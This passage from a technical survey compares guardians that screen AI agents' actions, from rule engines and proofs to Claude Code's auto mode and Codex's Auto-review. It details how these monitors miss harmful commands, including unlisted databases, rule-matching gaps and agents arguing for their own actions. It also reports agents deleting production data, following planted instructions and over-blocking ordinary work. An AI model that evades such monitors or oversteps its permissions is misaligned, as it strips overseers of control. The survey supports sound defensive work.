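In this small sample, the difference comes from three tasks. The guardian turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one that would have succeeded. It did not prevent 15 of the 17 unsafe outcomes. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that the hazards that mislead agents are also hard for guardians to recognize.

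OSGuard's "unrelated" label covers only part of what makes an action useless. Most of the unrelated examples came from a model that invented a different task for the same screen, so they don't show an agent failing at the right task. The guardian also doesn't receive earlier actions, so it couldn't tell a tenth restart from a first one unless the screen showed the difference.

### Whether to block an action for being useless

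One reason to block useless actions is that almost every action carries some risk and uses some resources, so an action with no expected benefit is a bad bet even when the risk is small. The harm can also build up over repeated actions. Several restarts, for example, can prolong an outage and delay when a human looks at it, even if no single restart is disastrous. A guardian that checks only whether each action is dangerous will let this happen.

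The main objection is that judging whether an action is beneficial takes nearly as much competence as doing the task. To know whether a restart will help, for example, the guardian has to diagnose the fault, but the agent has usually read more of the logs. If the guardian could diagnose faults better than the agent, it should probably do the agent's job instead. Doshi keeps diagnosis out of the guardian, partly so that people can audit its decisions.

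The other problem is false blocks, since much good work looks useless at the time. A developer may run a test that is expected to fail, or try a fix mainly to rule out a cause. OSGuard, whose 324 actions include 49 acceptable steps from ordinary desktop tasks, gives some idea of the error rate. GPT 5.1 rejected 6 of the 49 (12%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 13 (27%), and Gemini 3 Pro Preview rejected none, so a high rate isn't inevitable. But even a 5% rate would mean 10 mistaken blocks in a session with 200 acceptable actions, compared with about one at the 0.4% rate that Anthropic first measured for auto mode.

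The objections are weaker for sanity than for benefit. A guardian can check whether a branch is protected, whether a job number appears in an earlier output, or whether the same command has just failed three times, without knowing how to solve the user's problem. It makes sense to block or escalate on those grounds. Doubts about benefit should usually lead to advice or a spending limit, and to a block only when the action could also do serious harm. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* applies a similar principle to doubt in general, letting a reversible action proceed under monitoring at a level of doubt that can require escalation for an irreversible one.

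Apollo Research's Watcher comes closest to this division. It blocks single actions only if they could cause irreversible harm. Separate monitors periodically review the session and score it from 1 to 10 on nine kinds of failure, including a wrong diagnosis, invented information, long exploration with no result, and a command that fails three or more times without a change of strategy. If a score is too high, Watcher can insert a suggestion into the agent's context. Apollo Research says agents generally follow these suggestions, but this depends on the model and how far it has committed to the wrong path. In the payments example, Watcher might advise the agent to stop restarting the service, but the agent could ignore the advice.

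Other deployed tools check for less. Google's Chrome browser has a "User Alignment Critic", which Google describes as checking whether each action serves the user's stated goal before it runs. This tests whether the action is relevant, which is only part of whether it is beneficial. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about the action, so a malicious web page can't address it directly. The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025) reports that when the critic rejects an action, the agent has to plan again and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

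Auto mode is meant to stop potentially harmful actions that the user may not expect, so it isn't meant to catch actions that only waste time. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that checks whether an agent has interpreted its instructions properly, but only in consequential situations such as destructive changes or transfers of sensitive data. The service runs alongside the agent and can stop the conversation, though the action that raised the concern may already have finished.

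## Guardians built from rules, proofs and probability bounds

The simplest guardian is a set of hand-written rules. It runs in milliseconds and always gives the same verdict for the same input. More ambitious designs generate the rules from written policies, prove that the rules meet a specification, or calculate how likely an action is to lead to harm.

### From hook to verdict

A rule-based guardian needs a way to intercept actions. Some coding tools, including Claude Code, provide a hook that calls an outside program before a tool call runs. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure software, describes an experimental guardian called Prempti that uses this hook. Prempti passes each call to Falco, an established rule engine for monitoring servers. Falco compares the tool's name, command, file path and working folder with its rules, and returns a verdict of allow, deny or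 ask the user. A team can start in a monitoring mode, which logs the verdicts without enforcing them, to find rules that would block ordinary work.

One of Prempti's sample rules blocks commands that feed text, such as a downloaded script, straight into a shell. It searches the command for seven fragments, including `| bash` and `| sh`. As written, it would also block `cat report.pdf | sha256sum`, which harmlessly computes a file's fingerprint, because that command contains `| sh`. It would not match `curl $URL | sudo bash`, because `sudo` comes between `|` and `bash`. Splitting the command into separate programs before matching would fix both errors.

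Rules on tool calls also have a limit that better matching can't fix. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives those two commands but no information about what the program does. CNCF therefore recommends using Prempti in addition to a sandbox.

### One rule and three database commands

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, proposed a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. If the trigger occurs and every condition is true, the response follows. The general responses are to stop the agent, ask the user, make the agent's model reconsider, or run a predefined action. A rule for a production database might look like this:

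```
rule @inspect_production_loss
trigger
    RunSQL
check
    is_production_host
    removes_data
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The names under `check` refer to short functions that somebody has to write. Suppose `is_production_host` is true when the connection's address is on the team's list of production servers, and `removes_data` is true when the parsed statement is a DROP, TRUNCATE or DELETE. The rule then handles three commands as follows:

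| Command | Production host? | Removes data? | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `DROP TABLE bookings` on a disposable test server | No | Yes | Runs | Yes |
| `DROP TABLE bookings` on the production server | Yes | Yes | Asks the user | Yes |
| `UPDATE bookings SET customer = NULL` on the production server | Yes | No | Runs | No |

The third command erases the customer from every booking, but the rule misses it because UPDATE isn't on the list. The rule's author could add any UPDATE that has no WHERE clause, the part that limits which rows change. But a command ending in `WHERE id > 0` would still get through and could change every row. Asking about all updates would interrupt the user for each routine change to a booking. A better condition would count the affected rows, but the guardian would have to query the database to do that.

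The rule might also have failed on Replit, because Lemkin would have had no reason to list his development database as a production host.

### How well hand-written rules work

To test AgentSpec on code, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, which matches the data if it excludes two categories, with 58 runs between them, where the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 cases involving side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing.

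The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless. They did not test the rules on ordinary coding tasks, so it is unknown how often the rules would wrongly block everyday work.

With AgentSpec, a robot agent in a simulated household carried out none of the hazardous instructions it was given, compared with up to 79% in a category without it. The agent's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a driving simulator, AgentSpec's rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios. Evaluating the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average coding run took 25 seconds.

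These results are close to a best case, because the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. A real team has to guess which accidents to expect. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a tenth of the cases caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases and about 71% of the unsafe actions in the household tests. Some of these rules were too narrow and protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad. For example, when told to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, which stopped the robot from watering a houseplant.

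### Turning written policies into code

Organizations usually write their policies in prose, which a rule engine cannot run. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to translate them into code. The model reads the policy and the agent's log, plans what to check, and writes a short program that decides whether to allow the action. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old, but later tools still generate code.

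The argument for checking actions with code is that a program applies a policy literally. In one test, a nurse's question required a diagnosis database that nurses were not allowed to use. A language model that checked the request by reasoning in text added the database to the nurse's permitted list and granted access. GuardAgent's program compared the request with the actual list and denied access.

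With GPT-4, GuardAgent was right on 98.7% of 316 hospital questions and 90% of 200 web tasks. A plain GPT-4 judge that reasoned in words was right on 97.5% and 82.5%. GuardAgent missed fewer violations than the plain judge on the web tasks (20% against 35%) but more on the hospital questions (2.5% against none).

GuardAgent writes a new program for every decision, so it can also make a new mistake every time. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, extracted the rules in advance:

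1. A language model pulls individual rules out of documents such as the EU's AI Act or a company handbook, and rewrites each as a logical formula about yes-or-no facts.
2. It splits vague rules into specific ones and merges duplicates. Human experts can correct the result.
3. The system groups the rules by action, so that a proposed deletion triggers only the rules about deletions.
4. It learns a weight for each rule from real or simulated sessions.

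At run time, ShieldAgent establishes the relevant facts and uses the weighted rules to calculate two probabilities, one for the situation with the action and one for the situation without it. It allows the action only if the difference passes a set threshold. Chen and colleagues introduced weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing every rule absolutely can cause many false blocks. An action can therefore break a low-weight rule and still run.

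ShieldAgent found 90.1% of rule violations on its creators' benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ShieldAgent had an F1 score of 0.83 on one benchmark but 0.18 on another. GuardAgent's scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.77, depending on the model behind it. Although the paper promotes a rival tool, EVOLVE, the large gap between ShieldAgent's scores suggests that fixed policies transfer poorly to unfamiliar risks.

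EVOLVE writes new checks as it encounters new risks. With two of the models tested, a language model that reviewed the new checks judged that more than 20% contained security vulnerabilities, so EVOLVE audits each check before reusing it.

### Proving the policy before using it

Testing a policy program covers only the inputs somebody tried. A formal proof can cover every possible input. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, generate the program before the agent starts work and then try to prove it correct:

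1. A language model turns a written security request into a Python function and a separate list of formal constraints.
2. The system asks the user about ambiguities in the request. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading itself.
3. It generates test cases and revises the function until they pass.
4. A program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the constraints. If the proof fails, the error guides another revision.

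The proof takes the form {P} program {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before the program runs, condition Q holds when it finishes. For the bookings database, P could be "the environment is production and the statement removes data", and Q could be "the verdict is deny". A proof would show that no combination of inputs that satisfies P gets a different verdict.

The function still depends on a language model, which reads the session at run time and fills in inputs such as the environment. If the model had entered "development" for Lemkin's database, the function would have allowed the deletion, and the proof would still have been valid. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a model also writes the constraints, so users have to check that the constraints match what they intended.

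In tests with four models, between 50% and 64% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded. None succeeded with VeriGuard, or with a language model that simply judged whether each action complied with the policy. Agents finished more of their real tasks with VeriGuard (57% to 85%, depending on the model) than with the plain judge (40% to 68%). When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof, so the experiment provides no evidence that the proof itself stopped any attacks.

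How the guardian responded to a violation also affected the results. Blocking the tool call without explanation stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 44.6% of its tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken, without blocking the call, raised completion to 62.1% but let 11.9% of attacks succeed. Blocking the call and explaining why gave 63.3% completion and no successful attacks. This supports Codex's practice of returning a reason with each refusal.

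### Estimating where a session is heading

A rule can detect a dangerous command, but danger can also build up over steps that each look acceptable. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a tool first known as Pro2Guard, uses earlier sessions to estimate how often an agent in a given situation ends up in an unsafe one. Its model is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. The states are defined by yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen.

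An invented chain for an operations agent could have four states. The agent is working in staging, is holding a production credential, has finished, or has deleted production data. Finishing and deleting both end the session. Suppose the logs contain 100 steps from each of the other two states:

| From | To staging | To holding a credential | To finished | To deleted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
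| Holding a credential | 40 | 0 | 42 | 18 |

Let s be the probability that an agent in staging eventually deletes production data, and c the same probability for an agent holding a credential. Each depends on where the next step leads:

s = 0.60s + 0.10c

c = 0.40s + 0.18

The solution is s = 0.05 and c = 0.20. An agent in staging therefore has a 95% chance of staying safe, which falls to 80% once it picks up a credential. If the guardian's minimum is set at 90%, it intervenes when the agent picks up the credential, before the agent has proposed any deletion. If the minimum is 96%, it intervenes at the start of every session.

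ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every transition that is possible in principle, so that transitions missing from the logs don't get a probability of zero. The example leaves out this step.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
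| No guardian | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it replan | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest setting prevented most of the harm but also kept the agent from doing most of its work. Warning the agent let it do far more of the work, but it could ignore the warning.

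In driving tests, a 30% requirement caused no false alarms, a 50% requirement caused them on 75% of safe drives, and a 70% requirement caused them on every safe drive. With the 30% requirement, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, so some were too late to use.

The method guarantees that, given enough recorded sessions, the estimated probability of staying safe is within a chosen margin of the true probability, with a chosen level of confidence. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 sessions each. The researchers used 30, so the guarantee does not apply to their results.

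More sessions would not fix a badly chosen set of states. The chain assumes that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. In the invented example, an agent that received the credential from its user is in the same state as one that found it in an unrelated file, as at PocketOS, so the guardian would give both the same 80%. Adding a state for user-supplied credentials would solve this, but someone would first have to recognize that it was needed.

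### Taking the tools away from the agent

All of these guardians judge actions that the agent has already written. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the tools away from the agent. A strong model plans the task but can't run anything. For each step, it submits a contract that contains a goal of at most 100 words, an exact quotation from the user, and limits on where the step may write or send data. Ordinary code checks that the user wrote the quoted words. A smaller trusted model then decides how much of the goal the user authorized and writes the tool call itself.

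Using contracts has an advantage over approving or rejecting whole commands. In one test, the researchers inserted a request the user had never made into the planner's copy of the instructions. With contracts, the system completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs. With a reviewer that read the planner's commands and stated goals, it completed the task in only 16 of 30, because the reviewer had to refuse any command that mixed authorized and unauthorized work. Neither system carried out the inserted request.

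The contracts also leave a record for auditors. In the main test, the goals named all 56 objects the system changed, so an auditor could find every wrong target by comparing the contracts with the user's request.

However, on 96 ambiguous requests from AmPermBench, contracts did not reduce unauthorized actions compared with either of two reviewers. Unauthorized actions occurred in 10 runs with contracts, 10 with a reviewer that read only the user's words and the command, and 2 with a reviewer that also read the planner's goal. The last reviewer had the fewest partly because the system changed anything in only 9 of its runs, compared with 22 under contracts. The planner with its own tools and no guardian took unauthorized actions in 15 runs.

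When the researchers clarified which environment each request meant, every system acted more often, and contracts led to 29 unauthorized runs, compared with 14 with no guardian. The trusted model can't look at the environment. If the planner lists five jobs as "my stale jobs", the trusted model can confirm that the user wrote those words, but not that the jobs belong to the user. Instructing it to decline when unsure made almost no difference, because a precise list with an accurate quotation gave it no reason to be unsure. Contracts were also slow, taking a median of 179 seconds per run, compared with 25 for the planner alone.

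*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related system, IntentFlow, that has some of the missing facts. It checks each argument of a call separately and uses a directory to turn phrases such as "my manager" into an actual address. People maintain the directory's 15 entries by hand. That works for managers, but a similar list of everybody's stale jobs would be out of date within hours.

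### Acting on the worst plausible theory

ProbGuard relies on a single learned model, which may be wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes keeping many theories of how the world works. The guardian gives each theory a starting probability and updates it as evidence arrives. Before an action, it sets aside theories that have become implausible and blocks the action if the most harm predicted by any remaining theory exceeds a limit.

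In an invented example, an agent proposes to rebuild the tables in a database, and the guardian has three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| The database is a disposable copy | 90% | 0.1% |
| The database also serves live customers | 9% | 60% |
| A nightly job copies this database over the live one | 1% | 95% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is about 6.4%, so a guardian that used this average with a limit of 10% would allow the action. Under the proposal, if the guardian sets aside theories with a probability below 5%, it blocks the action because the worst remaining prediction is a 60% chance of harm.

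The mathematical result rests on a fact about updating probabilities. Choose a small number δ as the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its starting value, however much evidence arrives. It follows that

P(harm if the true theory holds) ≤ max over i [P(i | evidence) × P(harm | i)] ÷ [δ × P₀(true theory)]

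Here i runs over all the theories, and P₀ is the starting probability. This bound can be too loose to use. In the example, the largest product is 0.09 × 0.60 = 0.054. If δ is 0.1 and the true theory's starting probability is 0.5, the bound is 0.054 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 1.08, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

A second, more useful result applies when the cutoff for plausible theories is below δ × P₀(true theory). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then always stays among the plausible ones, so the highest chance of harm that any of them predicts is at least the true chance.

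This kind of caution can block ordinary actions. In the example, a 5% cutoff with δ = 0.1 covers the true theory only if its probability started above 50%. Covering a true theory that started at 1%, with δ = 0.05, would require a cutoff below 0.05%. The guardian would then have to keep theories with a probability of one in a thousand, and any of them could block an action by predicting disaster.

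The guarantee also holds only if the true theory is on the list from the start and the guardian calculates the probabilities exactly. Both conditions are unrealistic for a company's servers, where a complete theory would have to include the customers and every colleague with access. The theories need a definition of harm too, which the mathematics doesn't supply.

ProbGuard puts part of this idea into practice by calculating a probability of harm and intervening when it exceeds a limit. But it has no second theory to use when its chain is wrong. A modest extension would learn several chains from different sets of states and act on the most pessimistic one that still fits the logs.

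### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more general design with three parts. A world model describes how actions change the world, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, though it can be incomplete in other respects, and where possible it should overestimate rather than underestimate what could happen.

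Existing guardians implement some or all of this design on a small scale. VeriGuard has a specification and a verifier, but its proof covers the policy function, not what happens after an action. ProbGuard has a specification, a verifier and a world model, but its world model consists of a few states, such as the stove being on while the robot is out of the kitchen.

A world model for general use remains a research goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for models that an agent learns from experience and a verifier can analyze, and presents this as a vision supported by early results. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, warns that accurate prediction is not enough to make such a model safe, because errors in what the system observes, remembers or executes can still lead to unsafe decisions.

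Designs for cloud operations avoid some of this difficulty by checking current facts instead of predicting the future. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which the agent submits a structured request for what it intends to do. A separate control layer checks the request against the system's actual state and a set of policies, and carries it out if it passes. In the prototype's benchmark, this prevented every unsafe execution and added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The guarantee depends on every change going through the control layer and on the layer having all the relevant context.

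### What a proof covers

A proof about a guardian shows that its decisions meet a specification under stated assumptions. A guardian can meet its specification and still allow harmful commands. For example, someone could prove that the rule for the bookings database prompts the user before every DROP, TRUNCATE or DELETE on a listed production host. The command that erased the customer from every booking would still run, because the specification doesn't cover updates. So would a deletion on a live database that nobody had listed.

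The assumptions behind a proof can also fail. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proves that any action that runs stays within the bounds of the user's request. The proof assumes that no action bypasses the check and that the system's description of each tool's effects is accurate. It does not establish that the software classifies requests correctly, which is also necessary. The checking code also depends on other software. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a permission system whose core its developers proved correct with Rocq, a program for checking proofs, and notes that bugs in the trusted code could still invalidate the guarantees.

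A proof is still useful when a short specification comes close to describing the harm. One example is "Never send email outside the company", because a program can read the recipient's address and a person can review the rule in a minute. The proof removes one source of error, so reviewers can concentrate on the specification and the facts it relies on.

The request "Clean up old branches" is much harder to specify. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a general trade-off in which safeguards offer either broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement within a narrow scope. A team could prove that an agent never deletes a branch with unmerged work, but the guardian would still have to interpret the request to decide whether the user meant the remote branches at all.

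## Guardians built from language models

Fixed rules can't interpret a request like "clean up old branches", so the most widely used coding tools use a language model for such cases. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review are the best documented of these guardians. Both use rules for the easy cases, but they differ in which actions the model reviews and what it can read.

### How auto mode sorts actions

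Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). It designed auto mode to guard against four causes of dangerous actions. An agent can overstep while trying to help, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow a planted instruction, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned auto mode's guardian mainly to the first two because its internal testing had produced real examples of them. It had not seen an agent pursue its own goal in practice.

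Each action passes through up to three tiers:

1. **Fixed rules.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run immediately, and so do actions that match the user's own allow rules. Claude Code suspends any allow rule that would permit arbitrary code, such as one for every command beginning with `python`. Otherwise the commands most able to do damage would skip the review.
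2. **Project edits.** The agent can edit files in the project folder without review, because the developer can inspect and reverse those edits with version control.
3. **The guardian.** A separate model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project, and the launch of subagents (further agents that take on part of the task).

### The guardian's instructions

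The guardian's prompt combines fixed instructions with lists that users can change. The fixed instructions tell the model to judge an action by what it would do, however harmless the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the guardian judges the contents of the script. It treats several commands joined by `&&` as one action. If a Python script assembles a shell command from pieces, the guardian has to work out the full command before judging it.

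The lists set the policy:

- **Trusted places.** By default, the guardian treats only the working folder and the repository's existing remotes as inside the user's boundary. A company can add its own code repositories, storage and web domains.
- **Block rules.** The first version had more than twenty. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent had no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work.
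- **Exceptions.** These allow harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise catch, such as installing a package that the project already lists.

The block rules have since become longer and more specific. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 includes rules against using a wildcard to delete files from a shared temporary folder, disabling a test that protects a security feature, and sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window to operate its interface. Anthropic has also loosened some rules. In March, auto mode blocked direct pushes to a repository's main branch, but it now allows them by default.

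Users write their additions as ordinary sentences. Anthropic's configuration guide explains what happens when rules conflict:

1. A hard deny blocks the action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers data leaks.
2. A soft deny blocks the action unless an exception or the user clears it.
3. A matching exception clears a soft deny.
4. A specific request from the user clears any soft deny that remains.

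A request must be specific to count as approval. "You can force-push" doesn't authorize a force-push, because the user must also name the branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. These rules address the main cause of misses in the first tests, which was that the guardian accepted a vague request or an earlier approval as consent. The documentation doesn't report how reliably the model follows the rules.

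Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the guardian blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it has passed. The ban exists only in the transcript, so it can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which takes effect before the guardian runs.

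A company that relies on soft denies has a similar problem, because any developer can add an exception that overrides them. Anthropic's tool does not read these lists from a project's own folder, though, so a downloaded repository cannot add its own exceptions.

### A fast verdict and a slow one

The guardian reviews an action in one or two stages. In the first, the model decides whether to block the action, with instructions to lean towards blocking, and answers with a single token, yes or no. If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the same model gets the same prompt again with a different last line, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding.

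In March, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only what the first has flagged, so it can turn a block into an approval but never the reverse. False blocks can therefore only fall, and misses can only rise:

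False-block rate = f₁ × f₂

Miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

Here f₁ and m₁ are the error rates of the first stage, f₂ is the share of its false alarms that the second stage fails to clear, and m₂ is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage wrongly releases. Anthropic's figures imply that f₂ is about 5%, and that m₂ is about 11% for overeager actions and about 4% for leaks.

Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. If one call in a thousand is dangerous, then over 10,000 calls the second stage would prevent about 810 mistaken blocks and let through one more dangerous action. Most developers would accept that on a personal project, but perhaps not if the extra action could delete a production database.

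With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any damage that nobody noticed. The 6.6% is probably too favorable, because Anthropic tuned the first stage on these same cases.

The guardian has changed since March. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Apollo Research tested the guardian before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and included some attacks that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic reports that, among those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared.

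### What auto mode withholds from its guardian

In Claude Code, the guardian reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose and all tool output from the guardian's input.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for its own action. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a target definitely belonged to the agent, and a guardian that read this could accept the claim. The monitor that read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning accepted such claims and flagged almost none of the model's actions.

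Planted instructions usually enter a session through tool outputs. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries. The guardian isn't given the file's contents, but it can still block the upload because the user didn't ask for one. When Anthropic tried including the prose and the tool outputs, the guardian did worse on the overeager actions. The company suspects that a short transcript is easier to judge and gives the agent's framing less influence.

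But removing the outputs also hides relevant facts, such as where a job number came from. It causes several other difficulties:

- **Unknown targets.** If the agent proposes `rm -rf "$VAR"` and nothing in the visible transcript sets the variable, the guardian can't tell what the command would delete. It blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path.
- **Unknown audiences.** A command that looks up whether a repository is public doesn't help, because the guardian doesn't see the answer. Unless the repository's address or the user's words indicate otherwise, it assumes that the repository is private.
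- **Delegated work.** A subagent's instructions come from the main agent, but in the subagent's transcript they look like a user's request. Everything the subagent does can then appear authorized. Claude Code therefore has the guardian check the task before the subagent starts, while the original request is still visible. It also checks the subagent's work at the end and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

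Anthropic still withholds tool outputs from the guardian but has restored a few facts, such as the repository's status before a hard reset. Companies can supply other facts by writing a small program that adds a note to a tool's result for the guardian to read. For example, a company could report who owns each job on its cluster.

### How Auto-review works in Codex

Codex sends far fewer actions to its guardian, because most actions run inside its sandbox. OpenAI's documentation lists the main actions that trigger a review: a command that needs to run outside the sandbox, a blocked network request, an edit outside the permitted folders, a visit to a new website, and certain calls to outside services. An approval applies only to that request and doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

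The reviewer is another Codex agent with a narrower job. It reads the exact request and a condensed transcript that includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the tool calls and their outputs, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information with read-only commands, though OpenAI says it rarely does. This lets it find out who owns a job before approving its cancellation, which auto mode's guardian often can't do. However, it also reads text an attacker may have written.

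OpenAI's first version of the reviewer expressed risk as a single number. The released version rates the risk of an action separately from the user's authorization for it. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the risk levels as low, medium, high and critical, and the authorization levels as unknown, low, medium and high. The reviewer also gives a written reason.

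OpenAI's security guide explains how the ratings combine. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if no policy forbids them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorization from the user. The reviewer denies critical-risk actions regardless. The cases and ratings below are invented:

| User's request | Proposed action | Risk | Authorization | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete 40 remote branches | High | Low | Deny |
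| "Delete the remote branch `old-menu`" | Delete that branch | High | High | Approve |
| "Why does the build fail?" | Download a public manual | Low | Medium | Approve |
| "Post our customer passwords on this forum" | Post them | Critical | High | Deny |

The policy is weak on medium-risk actions because it doesn't require the user's permission for them. As a result, in tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, Codex's guardian approved several out-of-scope actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorized.

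### OpenAI's figures

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests it received, or about 99%. The approval rate for all actions was 99.93%. Codex stopped for the user 3 times, compared with the 720 stops that manual approval would have required. This is close to the 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues report overall.

These numbers describe convenience. They give no indication of how many of the 713 approved actions the reviewer should have denied. Real sessions contain too few dangerous actions to measure this, so OpenAI used synthetic ones:

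| Test | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection, three types of attack | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| MonitoringBench, hard cases | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The MonitoringBench figure is more lenient than the others because it counts a session as caught if the reviewer would have denied any action in it, even one that came after the damage.

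### The two designs compared

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | All except read-only tools, project edits and actions that narrow allow rules permit | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary and some calls to outside services |
| Agent's prose | Withheld | Visible messages included, hidden reasoning withheld |
| Tool outputs | Withheld | Included |
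| Extra facts | Claude Code supplies a few | The reviewer can run read-only checks |
| Form of verdict | Allow or block, in one or two stages | Ratings of risk and authorization, plus a decision |
| Never approved | Hard denies, such as data leaks | Critical-risk actions |
| Misses on overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Blocks in ordinary use | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of requests to cross the boundary |

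The error rates in the table don't show which guardian is better, because Anthropic tested on real mistakes and OpenAI on invented ones, which can be easier to recognize. OpenAI's 0.9% also covers only requests that had reached the edge of the sandbox. Both companies have changed their guardians since these tests, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August.

Anthropic keeps the agent's arguments and any attacker's text away from its guardian, and accepts that the guardian will sometimes lack a fact as a result. OpenAI gives its reviewer more evidence and relies on it to recognize manipulation. The Codex reviewer can also check more thoroughly, because it handles a small share of all actions.

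### What happens after a refusal

As in the branch example, both tools return a refusal to the agent so that it can look for a safer way to proceed. Auto mode used to explain its refusals in writing, but in most sessions it now names only the rule that the action matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". The rule name gives the agent less information than a written explanation, but more than an unexplained failure would.

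At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with 500 reviewed actions would have two mistaken blocks on average. If every block ended the session and mistakes occurred at random, only about 13% of such sessions would finish. If the agent can continue after a block, it usually needs one more attempt to recover from a mistaken one.

Unexplained blocks can be much more expensive. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 tasks with and without strict security limits. The operating system enforced the limits on network access, file changes and administrator rights, and an agent that hit one saw only an ordinary error. Under the limits, every agent's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The extra failures came mostly from agents running out of time or submitting a wrong solution,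 and rarely from agents giving up early.

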